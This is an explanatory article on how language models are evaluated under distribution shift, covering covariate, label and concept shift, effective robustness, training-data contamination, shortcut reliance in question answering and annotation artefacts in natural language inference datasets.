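# Robustness of language models under distribution shift, and what their failures show about what they learned

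## How language models are trained and tested, and what can shift

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the words of a text, given the words before or around them. Chatbots, translation systems and many text classifiers use such models. Robustness under distribution shift is how well a model maintains its performance when the texts it processes in use differ from its training texts. By 2019 models had reached human-level scores on several standard language tests, but researchers soon found that the same models failed on items slightly different from those in the tests. Much research since then treats these failures as evidence about what the models learned.

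### Training and testing

Most models go through several stages of training. In *pretraining*, the training program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) or a missing one in a very large corpus of text. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. Later stages use far less data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the full training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, contains about 4.6 trillion tokens, more than 99% of them in pretraining. Post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant, uses 1.6 billion tokens.

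*Fine-tuning* is further training of a pretrained model on a narrower task, such as classifying film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. *Prompting* does not change the model's parameters. The user describes the task in a prompt, with either no examples (zero-shot) or a few worked examples (few-shot), and the model continues the text.

For decades, as Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) describe in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, researchers tested a model by splitting one dataset at random, training on one part and scoring the model on the rest, the *held-out test set*. (NLP is natural language processing, the field that builds such systems.) The logic is statistical. Write x for an input, y for the correct output and P for the distribution from which the pairs (x, y) come. Training lowers the average error on a finite sample from P. What the developer wants is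 a low expected error,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(x,y)],$$

where ℓ measures how wrong the model's output is. The held-out items are a fresh sample from P, so they give a fair estimate of this quantity.

But the estimate holds only for P. If the people who built the dataset left in a regularity unrelated to the task, a random split puts it in both the training and test sets, and a model that exploits it can score as well as a model that does the task. This makes it hard to interpret gains like the rise in scores on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 in less than a year.

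Natural language inference (NLI) is one of two tasks that recur in this research. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the premise "Two musicians are playing violins in a park" entails "People are making music", contradicts "Nobody is playing an instrument" and leaves open whether "The musicians are sisters" is true. The contradiction contains a negation word, "nobody", which is typical. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, reports that crowd workers asked to write contradictions for NLI datasets often used "not" or "never". Negation words therefore predicted the label "contradiction" in both the training data and the held-out test data.

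In *extractive question answering*, the model receives a passage and a question and must pick out the part of the passage that answers the question. If the passage is "The library reopened in November 2014 after a renovation by the architect Ana Ruiz" and the question is "When did the library reopen?", the answer is "November 2014". A program that answered every "when" question with any date from the passage would also get this right, because the passage contains only one date. A decision rule like this, which works on most training examples but is not the intended task, is called a *shortcut*.

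### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift means that the joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs differs between training and testing:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x,y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x,y).$$

As it stands this is very permissive. Michel points out that it covers a two-way classification task in which every correct answer flips between training and testing, and no model could reasonably cope with that. It helps to ask which part of the distribution has changed. A joint distribution factorises in two ways,

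$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y),$$

and the common types of shift correspond to a change in one factor while its partner stays fixed.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but P(y | x) does not. For example, a translation system trained mostly on news articles may be used on social media comments, which are full of slang, typing errors and abbreviations such as "tbh". A given sentence still has the same correct translation, but the inputs now include sentences that were rare or absent in the training data.

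*Label shift* is a change in P(y), the frequency of the answers, while P(x | y) stays fixed. Suppose a certain phrase occurs in 10% of toxic comments and 1% of harmless ones. If half of the training comments are toxic, a comment containing the phrase is toxic with probability 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.005), or about 91%. On a forum where only 1% of comments are toxic, the probability is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0099), or about 9%. A filter that flags the phrase would be wrong about roughly nine in ten of the comments it flags there, even though the wording of toxic and harmless comments has not changed.

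In *concept shift*, the correct answer for the same input changes, so P(y | x) changes while P(x) does not. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. Michel mentions slurs reclaimed by members of a minority, where a sentence's toxicity depends on who is speaking. Without such context, it is unclear what a robust model should do. The usual remedy is to add the context to the input, for instance the words "software review", which turns the concept shift into a covariate shift or removes it.

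Researchers use these terms differently. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for what Michel calls concept shift, and "full shift" for a simultaneous change in P(x) and P(y | x). Most research on robustness concerns covariate shift, because if the task has stayed the same, a drop in the score may reflect a failure of the model.

### Domains, biases and attacks

Researchers obtain shifted data in quite different ways, and three research communities grew up around them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, bring them under one definition. ("Out-of-distribution", or OOD, data come from a distribution other than that of the training data; "in-distribution", or ID, data come from the same one.)

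*Natural domain shift* arises, without anyone constructing it, when the test texts come from a different genre or population of writers than the training texts. Models trained on MultiNLI, an NLI dataset that spans ten genres, still do worse on SNLI, an NLI dataset built from image captions. Question-answering models trained on Wikipedia do badly on newspaper articles, Reddit posts and product reviews.

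Researchers who study *dataset bias* start by suspecting that some feature of the training data, such as the negation words in NLI, predicts the answer in the dataset but not in the task in general. They then build test data in which the feature no longer helps or predicts the wrong answer. For question answering, Jia and Liang added a sentence to each passage that shares words with the question but does not answer it, and models tended to pick their answer from the added sentence.

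An *adversarial perturbation* is a small edit chosen to make a particular model go wrong while the correct answer stays the same. The attacker takes an item that the model gets right and searches for an edit that works, such as swapped letters ("plcae" for "place"), a synonym or a paraphrase. Some attacks use the model's parameters to find the word the model is most sensitive to, some use its output probabilities, and others use only its final answers. Because the items are chosen to defeat the model, its accuracy on them means little, so researchers report how often the attack succeeds.

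Li and colleagues treat all three as covariate shift, but they note cases where this doesn't hold. Edits found by an algorithm that uses the model's parameters can change what human readers consider the correct answer. One paraphrase test has balanced answers among sentence pairs that share many words, which can change P(y) too. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, cite a study of existing perturbation techniques in which a significant portion of the edited items no longer had their original answer or left human raters in disagreement, so a model's apparent failure on such items may be an error in the answer key.

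Robustness on one kind of test can't be assumed to carry over to another. Wang and colleagues cite findings that making image classifiers robust to artificial perturbations gave them little or no robustness to natural shifts. They add that this question has been little studied for text.

### The GenBench taxonomy

A finer classification comes from Hupkes and colleagues, whose GenBench taxonomy describes any experiment on generalisation along five axes.

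| Axis | What it records | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why the researchers ran the test | Practical; cognitive; intrinsic; fairness and inclusivity |
| Type of generalisation | What the test is meant to capture | Compositional; structural; across tasks; across languages; across domains; robustness |
| Type of shift | Which part of the distribution changes | Covariate; label (in the sense of concept shift); full; assumed; multiple |
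| Source of shift | How the differing data came about | Naturally occurring; artificial split of a natural corpus; one side generated; everything generated |
| Locus of shift | Between which stages the data differ | Training and test; fine-tuning and its test; pretraining and further training; pretraining and test; multiple |

Researchers with a cognitive motivation want to know whether models generalise as people do, or what models can teach us about people. Those with an intrinsic motivation want to know whether the model learned the task as its makers intended. They treat a failure to generalise as proof that it did not, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a low score. Compositional generalisation requires correctly interpreting new combinations of known parts, while structural generalisation concerns only grammatical form.

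The locus of a shift helps identify the cause of a failure. Suppose researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on MultiNLI and test it on NLI sentence pairs written so that negation words mislead. In the taxonomy, this is a robustness test with an intrinsic motivation and a covariate shift. The shift comes from generated test data, and its locus is between the fine-tuning data and the test data. If the model fails, the fine-tuning data may be at fault, and the same pretrained model might have used a better rule after fine-tuning on a different dataset.

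Hupkes and colleagues used the scheme to classify 619 experiments from 449 papers. The vast majority studied covariate shift. Almost half used naturally occurring shifts, and only 11% used fully generated data. Fairness was the motivation for 3%. More than a fifth of the experiments with a practical motivation relied on artificial splits or generated data, and it is doubtful how well their results apply to a system in use.

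### Unknown pretraining data

All these definitions require comparing the test data with the training data. This is fairly easy for a classifier trained on one dataset. But developers of large language models often do not release the pretraining corpus, and a corpus of trillions of tokens is hard to inspect even when it is public. The GenBench category of *assumed shift* covers these cases, in which researchers assume without checking that their test items are new to the model. This category's share rose over the five years before the review, mostly in studies that test a pretrained model directly. In these studies, "out of distribution" is a guess, which researchers can improve in several ways.

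**Searching the corpus.** When training data are open, researchers can search them for text that matches a model's answer. The OLMoTrace system uses a sorted index of the whole OLMo corpus to find every long word-for-word match in about 4.5 seconds. It doesn't find paraphrases, and Liu and colleagues warn that a match did not necessarily cause the answer.

Searching training data for verbatim copies of test items misses most contamination. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for "semantic duplicates", training items that are worded differently from a test item but whose solution is enough to solve it. They searched all the post-training data of the open model Olmo 3 and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, first comparing texts by numerical similarity and then using a language model to judge the matches. Every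 problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems from the programming-contest site CodeForces. None of the standard filters removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

Even rare duplicates of test items in the training data can raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on data with 4 synthetic duplicates in every 10,000 items, which they estimated to be the natural rate. Scores on the story-based reasoning test MuSR rose by 10 to 11 percentage points on items whose own duplicates were not in the training data. So the exact text of a held-out test item can be absent from the training data and the item can still be close to in-distribution.

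**Counting terms.** A coarser approach tests whether accuracy rises with a term's frequency in the corpus. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) gave multiplication problems to GPT-J-6B, a model whose pretraining corpus, the Pile, is public. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile and compared accuracy on the most frequent tenth of first operands with accuracy on the rarest tenth. With two worked examples in the prompt, accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on the most frequent tenth. Accuracy on problems with 24 and on problems with 23 differed by more than 20 points. For addition, which the model got right 88.2% of the time, the gap between the most frequent and rarest tenths was 16.8 points.

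Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned multiplication in general should show no such gap. But their evidence is a correlation, and part of it may arise because frequent numbers are often small or round, and so easier to multiply. The pattern also depends on the task. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) compares the output probabilities of models with public training data to counts of word sequences in that data, and reports no significant dependence on these counts for translation or grade-school mathematics problems.

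Test items written after a model's training data were collected cannot be in that data word for word. Miller and colleagues built four new test sets for SQuAD, a standard extractive question-answering dataset, and Wang and colleagues report that most systems failed to generalise to them. Changing the names and numbers in published mathematics problems takes less work. Neither method rules out semantic duplicates, since a new exercise in flattening a nested list closely resembles thousands of older ones.

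If a developer keeps the training corpus secret but discloses the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, outsiders may be able to infer from statistical tests what the model was trained on. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) uses these probabilities to test whether a whole dataset was absent from training, as claims about out-of-distribution data require. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, object that most methods for identifying training data do not control their rate of false identifications. Their own method does, but it requires a set of texts known to be absent from training.

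Researchers can be sure what a model was trained on only if they train it from scratch on data they chose. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a model on TinyStories, a corpus of machine-written children's stories with almost no typing errors, and then added errors to the test inputs. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) used strings of letters instead of language. Their models learned to apply two operations in sequence and write out the steps. One operation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet (APPLE becomes NCCYR), and the other moves the first letter to the end (APPLE becomes PPLEA). The models got the whole chain of steps right 100% of the time on sequences of operations from the training data, 0.01% of the time on a new sequence of familiar operations, and never when an operation was unfamiliar.

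It is clear which data was out of distribution here, but less clear how far the result generalizes, because the models had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters and were trained only on letter strings. Zhao and colleagues also found that the models could generally adapt quickly with further training in which only 0.015% of the data was of the unseen kind. If large models behave similarly, a tiny amount of relevant text in a corpus of trillions of tokens could determine whether a test item counts as new, and a search of 1% of that corpus could easily miss it.

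## How robustness is measured

Even if researchers know a test set was new to a model, they still have to turn its answers into a measure of robustness. One model can be more robust than another by one common measure and less robust by a different one, and models that have learned quite different rules can do well on any of these measures.

### OOD accuracy, accuracy drop and effective robustness

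The simplest measure is *OOD accuracy*, the share of correct answers on the OOD test set. The *accuracy drop* is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy. A survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), lists both among the standard metrics. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) use two hypothetical models to show that the two measures can rank models differently. Model A scores 0.80 on ID data and 0.75 on OOD data, while Model B scores 0.90 and 0.76. B's OOD accuracy is one percentage point higher, but its accuracy drops by 14 percentage points, compared with 5 for A.

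Someone choosing a system for use on the shifted data should pick B, which gives slightly more right answers. The drop seems more relevant to a researcher asking whether a model's rule carries over to new data. But it can mislead, because a program that guesses at random between two answers scores 50% on both test sets and so has no drop.

The two test sets may also differ in difficulty, so a lower score on one doesn't necessarily show a failure to generalise. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) splits a reading-comprehension dataset into questions about CNN articles and questions about Daily Mail articles. After fine-tuning on CNN, BERT, an early pretrained language model, scored 53.2% on CNN questions and 46.7% on Daily Mail questions. After fine-tuning on the Daily Mail instead, it still scored higher on CNN questions (51.8%)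 than on Daily Mail questions (48.2%), so the Daily Mail questions are probably harder.

Taori and colleagues therefore proposed *effective robustness*, which is a model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy expected from its ID accuracy:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)).$$

To get the baseline β, researchers test many ordinary models on both datasets, plot one accuracy against the other and fit a curve. They usually fit a straight line after a logit transformation,

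$$\text{logit}(\beta(x)) = w\,\text{logit}(x) + b, \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x},$$

because accuracies can't go above 1 and a gain of one point means more near the top of the scale. (Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors.) If the OOD test set is harder for everyone, the baseline is lower for everyone, so difficulty no longer counts against a particular model.

Suppose the shift halves ordinary models' odds of a correct answer (w = 1 and b = −ln 2). Model A's ID odds are 4 to 1, so its expected OOD odds are 2 to 1, an accuracy of about 0.67. Its actual OOD accuracy is 0.75, so its effective robustness is about +8 points. Model B's ID odds are 9 to 1, so its expected OOD accuracy is about 0.82, and its effective robustness is about −6 points. Model A is therefore more robust by both effective robustness and the drop in accuracy. But if the baseline were so flat that ordinary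 models with 90% ID accuracy scored less than one point higher on the OOD data than those with 80%, B would have the higher effective robustness despite its larger drop.

A method can give a model high effective robustness while making it less accurate under the shift. Taori and colleagues tested image classifiers trained to resist adversarial perturbations. On a test of small changes between neighbouring video frames, the classifiers' effective robustness averaged +6.7 points, but their accuracy under the shift averaged 8.5 points lower than that of comparable models without the special training. Taori and colleagues use *relative robustness* to mean the difference in accuracy under the shift between a model with an intervention and the same model without it. They want an intervention to improve both effective and relative robustness.

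### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness is useful only if the ID and OOD accuracies of ordinary models follow a trend. Those of image classifiers often follow one closely. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. One of their OOD sets, CIFAR-10.2, is a new collection of photographs whose makers imitated how the older dataset CIFAR-10 was built. A straight line fit the models' ID and CIFAR-10.2 accuracies with an R² of 0.997, after a transformation much like the logit. Changing the architecture, stopping training early or using only 1% of the training data moved a model along the same line.

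If every model is on the line, the OOD score can be calculated from the ID score, so it gives no further information about how the models differ. This makes it hard to use an OOD score to infer what rule a model learned.

Miller and colleagues give a simple case in which the line can be derived. There are two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and the inputs of each class form a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions with mean yμ and standard deviation σ. A linear classifier answers with the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Now let the shift change the mean to aμ + cΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation to gσ. Substituting these values gives

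$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{a}{g}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{c}{g\sigma}\,\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The first term is a line with the same slope for every classifier. The second depends on the classifier, but when the number of dimensions d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the term is only of order 1/√d.

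The argument holds only if Δ is independent of θ. If someone who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift, the relation can be far from linear. The same can probably happen with language test sets that target a suspected shortcut, since their makers choose the shift with the models' weaknesses in mind. Pretraining can also break the independence, because the pretraining data may contain information about the shift. A model can then end up above the line.

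The linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy also breaks down on some shifts that weren't designed to make models fail. Miller and colleagues trained classifiers to find tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from a hospital that wasn't in the training data. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. When they added random noise to photographs, the linear fit was poor (R² = 0.44), but it was much better (R² = 0.93) when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

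The trend between ID and OOD accuracy can even be negative. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) combined wrong labels in the training data with a spurious feature, one that predicts the answer in training but not in the task as a whole. Image models with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when few labels were wrong, but lower OOD accuracy when many were. The trend stayed positive when training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels.

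### From BERT to the first large language models

Early results for text were encouraging. Hendrycks and colleagues compared BERT and its successor RoBERTa with older text models on seven datasets. In one test, they trained models on long film reviews by the public and tested them on short reviews by critics. Accuracy fell from 89.9% to 63.7% for an LSTM (an older network that reads text one word at a time), from 91.0% to 83.0% for a convolutional network, and from 91.8% to 87.6% for BERT. The three had almost the same ID accuracy, so a higher starting point can't explain BERT's smaller drop.

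Larger versions of BERT did not have smaller drops in performance. RoBERTa was more robust than BERT, and one of the largest differences between them is RoBERTa's larger pretraining dataset. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because some of the older models used word representations computed from about 840 billion tokens, while BERT's pretraining corpus had about 3 billion.

Some of the shifts were also very mild and barely changed the score. A BERT model trained on NLI examples from telephone conversations scored 81.4% on telephone conversations and 82.3% on letters.

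In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) measured the effective robustness of more than 350 language models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, using SQuAD as the ID dataset and 15 other question-answering datasets as OOD. Most models lost accuracy under the shift. Fully fine-tuned models followed the same trend whatever their architecture and size, even when trained with either of two methods designed to improve robustness.

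Models that answered from a prompt, with or without worked examples, were well above the trend. The best fine-tuned model on SQuAD scored more than 10 points higher there than the best prompted model, but about the same on the out-of-distribution datasets. Fine-tuning seems to remove some of this robustness. When Awadalla and colleagues raised the number of training examples for GPT-type models from 16 to 1,024, effective robustness fell.

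The averages hide differences between datasets. Models' scores barely dropped on new questions about Wikipedia, which is also SQuAD's source. On SearchQA, a set of quiz-show questions with search results as passages, higher SQuAD scores came with little improvement, and most prompted models lost their advantage.

The prompted models may also have been less robust than they seemed. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared image models trained on ImageNet with image models trained on YFCC, using a third test set. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the ID test set, and the result reversed when YFCC was. A model does relatively badly on an ID test set that doesn't match its training data, which lowers its expected OOD accuracy and so raises its effective robustness.

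Shi and colleagues address this by predicting OOD accuracy from the accuracies on both ID test sets at once. In a similar comparison with models trained on CIFAR-10, their method reduced the average effective robustness of the ImageNet models on CIFAR-10.2 from 3.9 points to 0.6. The same objection applies to Awadalla and colleagues' zero-shot models because they had not been fine-tuned on SQuAD. Part of the models' advantage may come only from their low scores on SQuAD. If a large language model's pretraining corpus is secret, nobody outside its developer can build the matching ID test set that Shi and colleagues' method requires.

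*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the BOSS benchmark because earlier tests were too mild. BOSS covers sentiment analysis, toxic comment detection, natural language inference, named entity recognition and extractive question answering, with one in-distribution (ID) dataset and three out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets for each. Yuan and colleagues preferred OOD datasets that were unlike the ID dataset and on which a fine-tuned T5-large model did badly. After training on Amazon product reviews, T5-large scored 90.9% on other Amazon reviews. It scored 92.7% on IMDb film reviews, which BOSS leaves out, but 47.4% on DynaSent, which BOSS includes. People wrote some of the sentences in DynaSent to fool a model.

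On these harder shifts, the relation between ID and OOD performance varied by task. It was linear for sentiment analysis and named entity recognition. For question answering, OOD scores rose slowly at first and then quickly as ID scores improved. In NLI, scores on some OOD sets fell as MultiNLI scores rose, and recovered only for the best models. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn shortcuts such as word overlap and later learn the task itself. That would produce these curves, but they did not measure shortcut use as the models improved. For one set of adversarially edited toxic comments, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose.

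Yuan and colleagues also tested early large language models. With no examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 74.5% on DynaSent, against 47.4% for the fine-tuned T5 model, and 85.6% on Amazon reviews, against T5's 90.9%. But the comparison favours GPT-3.5, because the datasets were chosen partly for T5's failures on them. Taori and colleagues saw a strong version of this effect on ImageNet-A, which contains only images that one network had misclassified. Models weaker than that network scored near chance, and accuracy rose steeply among stronger ones. Yuan and colleagues also warn that it's unclear which of their datasets are OOD for a large language model.

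### Newer models and natural shifts

Later research on pretraining fits the idea that data matter more than design. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied how a language model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on another. They found that the pretraining data determined the trend, while model size, training settings and even switching from Transformers to Mamba, a quite different architecture, had limited effects. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) tried to predict OOD loss from the geometry of a model's internal representations, and found that ID loss was a better predictor.

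Detectors of machine-written text face a natural distribution shift whenever developers release a new model. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) trained detectors on the output of one language model and tested them on the output of others, including Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen and Llama 3.3. Detectors did better on a new model when its writing was harder to tell apart from the original model's, with a correlation of 0.755. The size of the shift therefore predicted much of the result, and a good OOD score on this task may only mean that two language models write alike.

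If robustness were a general property of a model, a model that did unexpectedly well on one OOD set should do unexpectedly well on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested this for NLI. They fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and the more recent OLMo 2, on up to 128 examples from either MultiNLI or SNLI, and tested them at many points during fine-tuning on seven other datasets. For each OOD dataset d and each point t they predicted the OOD score from the ID score and kept the residual,

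$$e^{d}_{t} = s^{d}_{t} - f^{d}(s^{\text{ID}}_{t}),$$

which is effective robustness computed within a single training run. They then correlated the residuals for each pair of OOD datasets.

The correlations followed no general pattern. The same two datasets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and neither larger models nor a different training set made the correlations more consistent. The scores themselves vary just as much. After training on MultiNLI, the largest OPT model scored 74.7% on SciTail, whose items come from science questions, and 48.6% on PAWS, which is slightly below chance. The largest OLMo 2 model scored 53.7% on SciTail and 66.9% on PAWS. Either model would look about 20 points more robust than the other, depending on which dataset a researcher picked.

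These models had at most 32 billion parameters, and checks for the test sets in their pretraining data were mostly inconclusive. The experiment also provides little evidence about chatbots that do NLI from a prompt without fine-tuning.

### OOD scores and reliance on shortcuts

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, checked directly whether out-of-distribution scores track the use of shortcuts. They ranked ten question-answering models in two ways. All ten were fine-tuned on SQuAD, and five were among the thirty most downloaded on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

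One ranking used the models' scores on five OOD datasets, counting only answers that matched the reference exactly. The other used their reliance on five known shortcuts:

- choosing an answer that contains words from the question
- choosing an answer close to words from the question
- choosing an answer near rare words that the question and passage share
- choosing an answer of a certain length
- choosing the first name, place or other entity of the type the question asks for

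For each shortcut, Štefánik and colleagues split SQuAD's validation set into items the shortcut can solve and items it can't. A model's reliance on the shortcut is the percentage of its accuracy that it loses from the first group to the second.

They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. A τ of 0.70 means the rankings agree on about 85% of pairs, and a τ of 0.09 means they agree on about 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance. In the table, a high τ means models with better scores on a dataset tended to rely less on shortcuts. The last column shows how much a new model, RoBERTa-Large, relied on shortcuts after training on that dataset instead of SQuAD.

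| Dataset | τ with average shortcut reliance | Accuracy lost without shortcuts after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 or 0.87 | 15.28% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 or 0.78 | 2.79% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.09% |
| SQuAD (ID) | 0.70 | 3.17% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.21% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.22% |

The paper gives conflicting values for TriviaQA and for AdversarialQA. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main result that an ordinary in-distribution test tracked shortcut reliance far better than SearchQA or NaturalQuestions did. Averaging the scores on all five out-of-distribution datasets gave 0.76, lower than TriviaQA alone.

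The choice of dataset matters most at the top of the ranking. A T5 model came first on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions but lost 4.65% of its accuracy on average when shortcuts didn't apply. An ELECTRA model that came first on neither lost 3.61%.

With only ten models, two unrelated rankings would produce values of τ with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the difference between 0.70 and 0.81 could easily be chance. The higher correlations may also be due largely to overall quality, since the weakest model, a small BERT, was at or near the bottom on almost everything. Štefánik and colleagues did not control for ID accuracy, as Boglioni and colleagues did. The average also hides the results for the shortcut that reduced accuracy most, answer length. Models lost between 10% and 17% of their accuracy when the answer did not have the expected length, but when they were ranked by OOD score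 and by how little they relied on answer length, τ was no higher than 0.29 for any OOD dataset. For NaturalQuestions it was −0.47, so models with better scores tended to rely on answer length more.

### When both datasets share a shortcut

Štefánik and colleagues use the last column of the table to explain part of their result. Models trained on the OOD datasets learned the same kinds of shortcut as models trained on SQuAD, which suggests that the shortcuts work in those datasets too. A shortcut that works in both SQuAD and an OOD dataset can raise a model's OOD score.

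To see how, divide a test set into items for which the shortcut gives the right answer, a fraction q of the total, and the rest. If a model has accuracy a₁ on the items where the shortcut works and a₂ on the others, its score is

$$q\,a_1 + (1-q)\,a_2.$$

Suppose one model relies heavily on a shortcut, with 95% accuracy on items where the shortcut works (a₁) and 30% where it fails (a₂). Another model hardly uses the shortcut, and its accuracies are 80% and 75%. On an out-of-distribution dataset where the shortcut works for 90% of items, the first model scores 88.5% and the second 79.5%. If the shortcut works for only half of the items, the ranking reverses, with scores of 62.5% and 77.5%, even though neither model has changed.

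The accuracy drop has the same weakness. If a₁ and a₂ stay the same under the shift, the drop is

$$(q_{\text{ID}} - q_{\text{OOD}})(a_1 - a_2).$$

The gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is zero if the model doesn't depend on a shortcut, but it is also zero if the shortcut works equally often in both datasets, however much the model depends on it. Effective robustness is a model's OOD accuracy minus β, the OOD accuracy expected from baseline models with the same in-distribution accuracy. It doesn't reveal this dependence either when the baseline models have learned the same shortcut, because β is fitted to their high OOD scores.

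Shared shortcuts can't explain every result in the table. Training on TriviaQA produced one of the models most reliant on shortcuts, yet scores on TriviaQA were the best guide to which models avoided them. Štefánik and colleagues found no property of the datasets that accounts for both results. They suspect that the poor results for SearchQA and NaturalQuestions come partly from formatting, such as the markers that separate search results in SearchQA passages. A score on these datasets would then partly measure how well a model handles the formatting.

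A single OOD score is therefore good evidence of how a model will do on more data of the same kind. If the answer key is sound, a low score is also evidence that the model doesn't follow a rule that is correct on both datasets. But a low score doesn't show which rule the model follows instead, and a high score may come from a shortcut that still works on the new data. To distinguish these cases, researchers need separate values for a₁ and a₂, which they can measure only once they have a particular shortcut in mind.

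## Shortcuts and spurious features

Researchers often find candidate shortcuts by examining how a dataset was built. Deciding whether a candidate is "spurious" is harder, because the word has several definitions that conflict in common cases. Showing that a particular model uses the candidate takes further experiments.

### Annotation artefacts

The correct label in NLI depends on how two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, relate, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than guess. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of this with fastText, a classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. Given only the hypothesis, fastText correctly labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test items and 53.9% and 52.3% of the items in MultiNLI's two test sets. A classifier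 that always gave the most common label would score about 35%.

The clues come from the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. For each premise, a worker had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. Workers seem to have settled on quick methods:

- For an entailment, they replaced a specific word with a general one ("dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument") or just deleted words from the premise.
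- For a neutral hypothesis, they added a plausible detail, such as a purpose, a cause or an adjective like "tall" or "sad".
- For a contradiction, they added a negation, as Michel also reports, or described an incompatible activity, often sleeping. SNLI's premises include many captions of dog photographs, so "cat" also predicts a contradiction.

The instructions given to SNLI's annotators probably encouraged some of these habits. The example premise was "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailment and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the neutral hypothesis. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI, and purpose clauses are typical of its neutral hypotheses. The length of a hypothesis is also a clue, since about half of those with 12 or more tokens are neutral.

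Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns *annotation artefacts*. To see how much the artefacts helped full NLI models, they split the test sets into "easy" items, which fastText had labelled correctly, and "hard" items, which it had labelled incorrectly. DIIN, the best of the three models they tested, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts.

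The gap between easy and hard items doesn't by itself show that DIIN relied on the same cues as fastText, because easy items may be easy for more than one reason. As Gururangan and colleagues note, "animal" does follow from "dog", so a model that compares the two sentences would also do well on such items. DIIN must also have used other information, because it got some hard items right, and a model that relied only on fastText's cues would get them all wrong.

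Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't remove the artefacts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained hypothesis-only classifiers on three machine-written NLI datasets and again got high accuracy. These classifiers did much better on the other machine-written datasets than on SNLI, which suggests that different language models produce some of the same artefacts. Negation is still a prominent cue in recent work. The hypothesis-only model in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) has "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as its top words for "contradiction". Its average confidence is 0.84 for that label, compared with 0.62 for "neutral" and 0.58 for "entailment".

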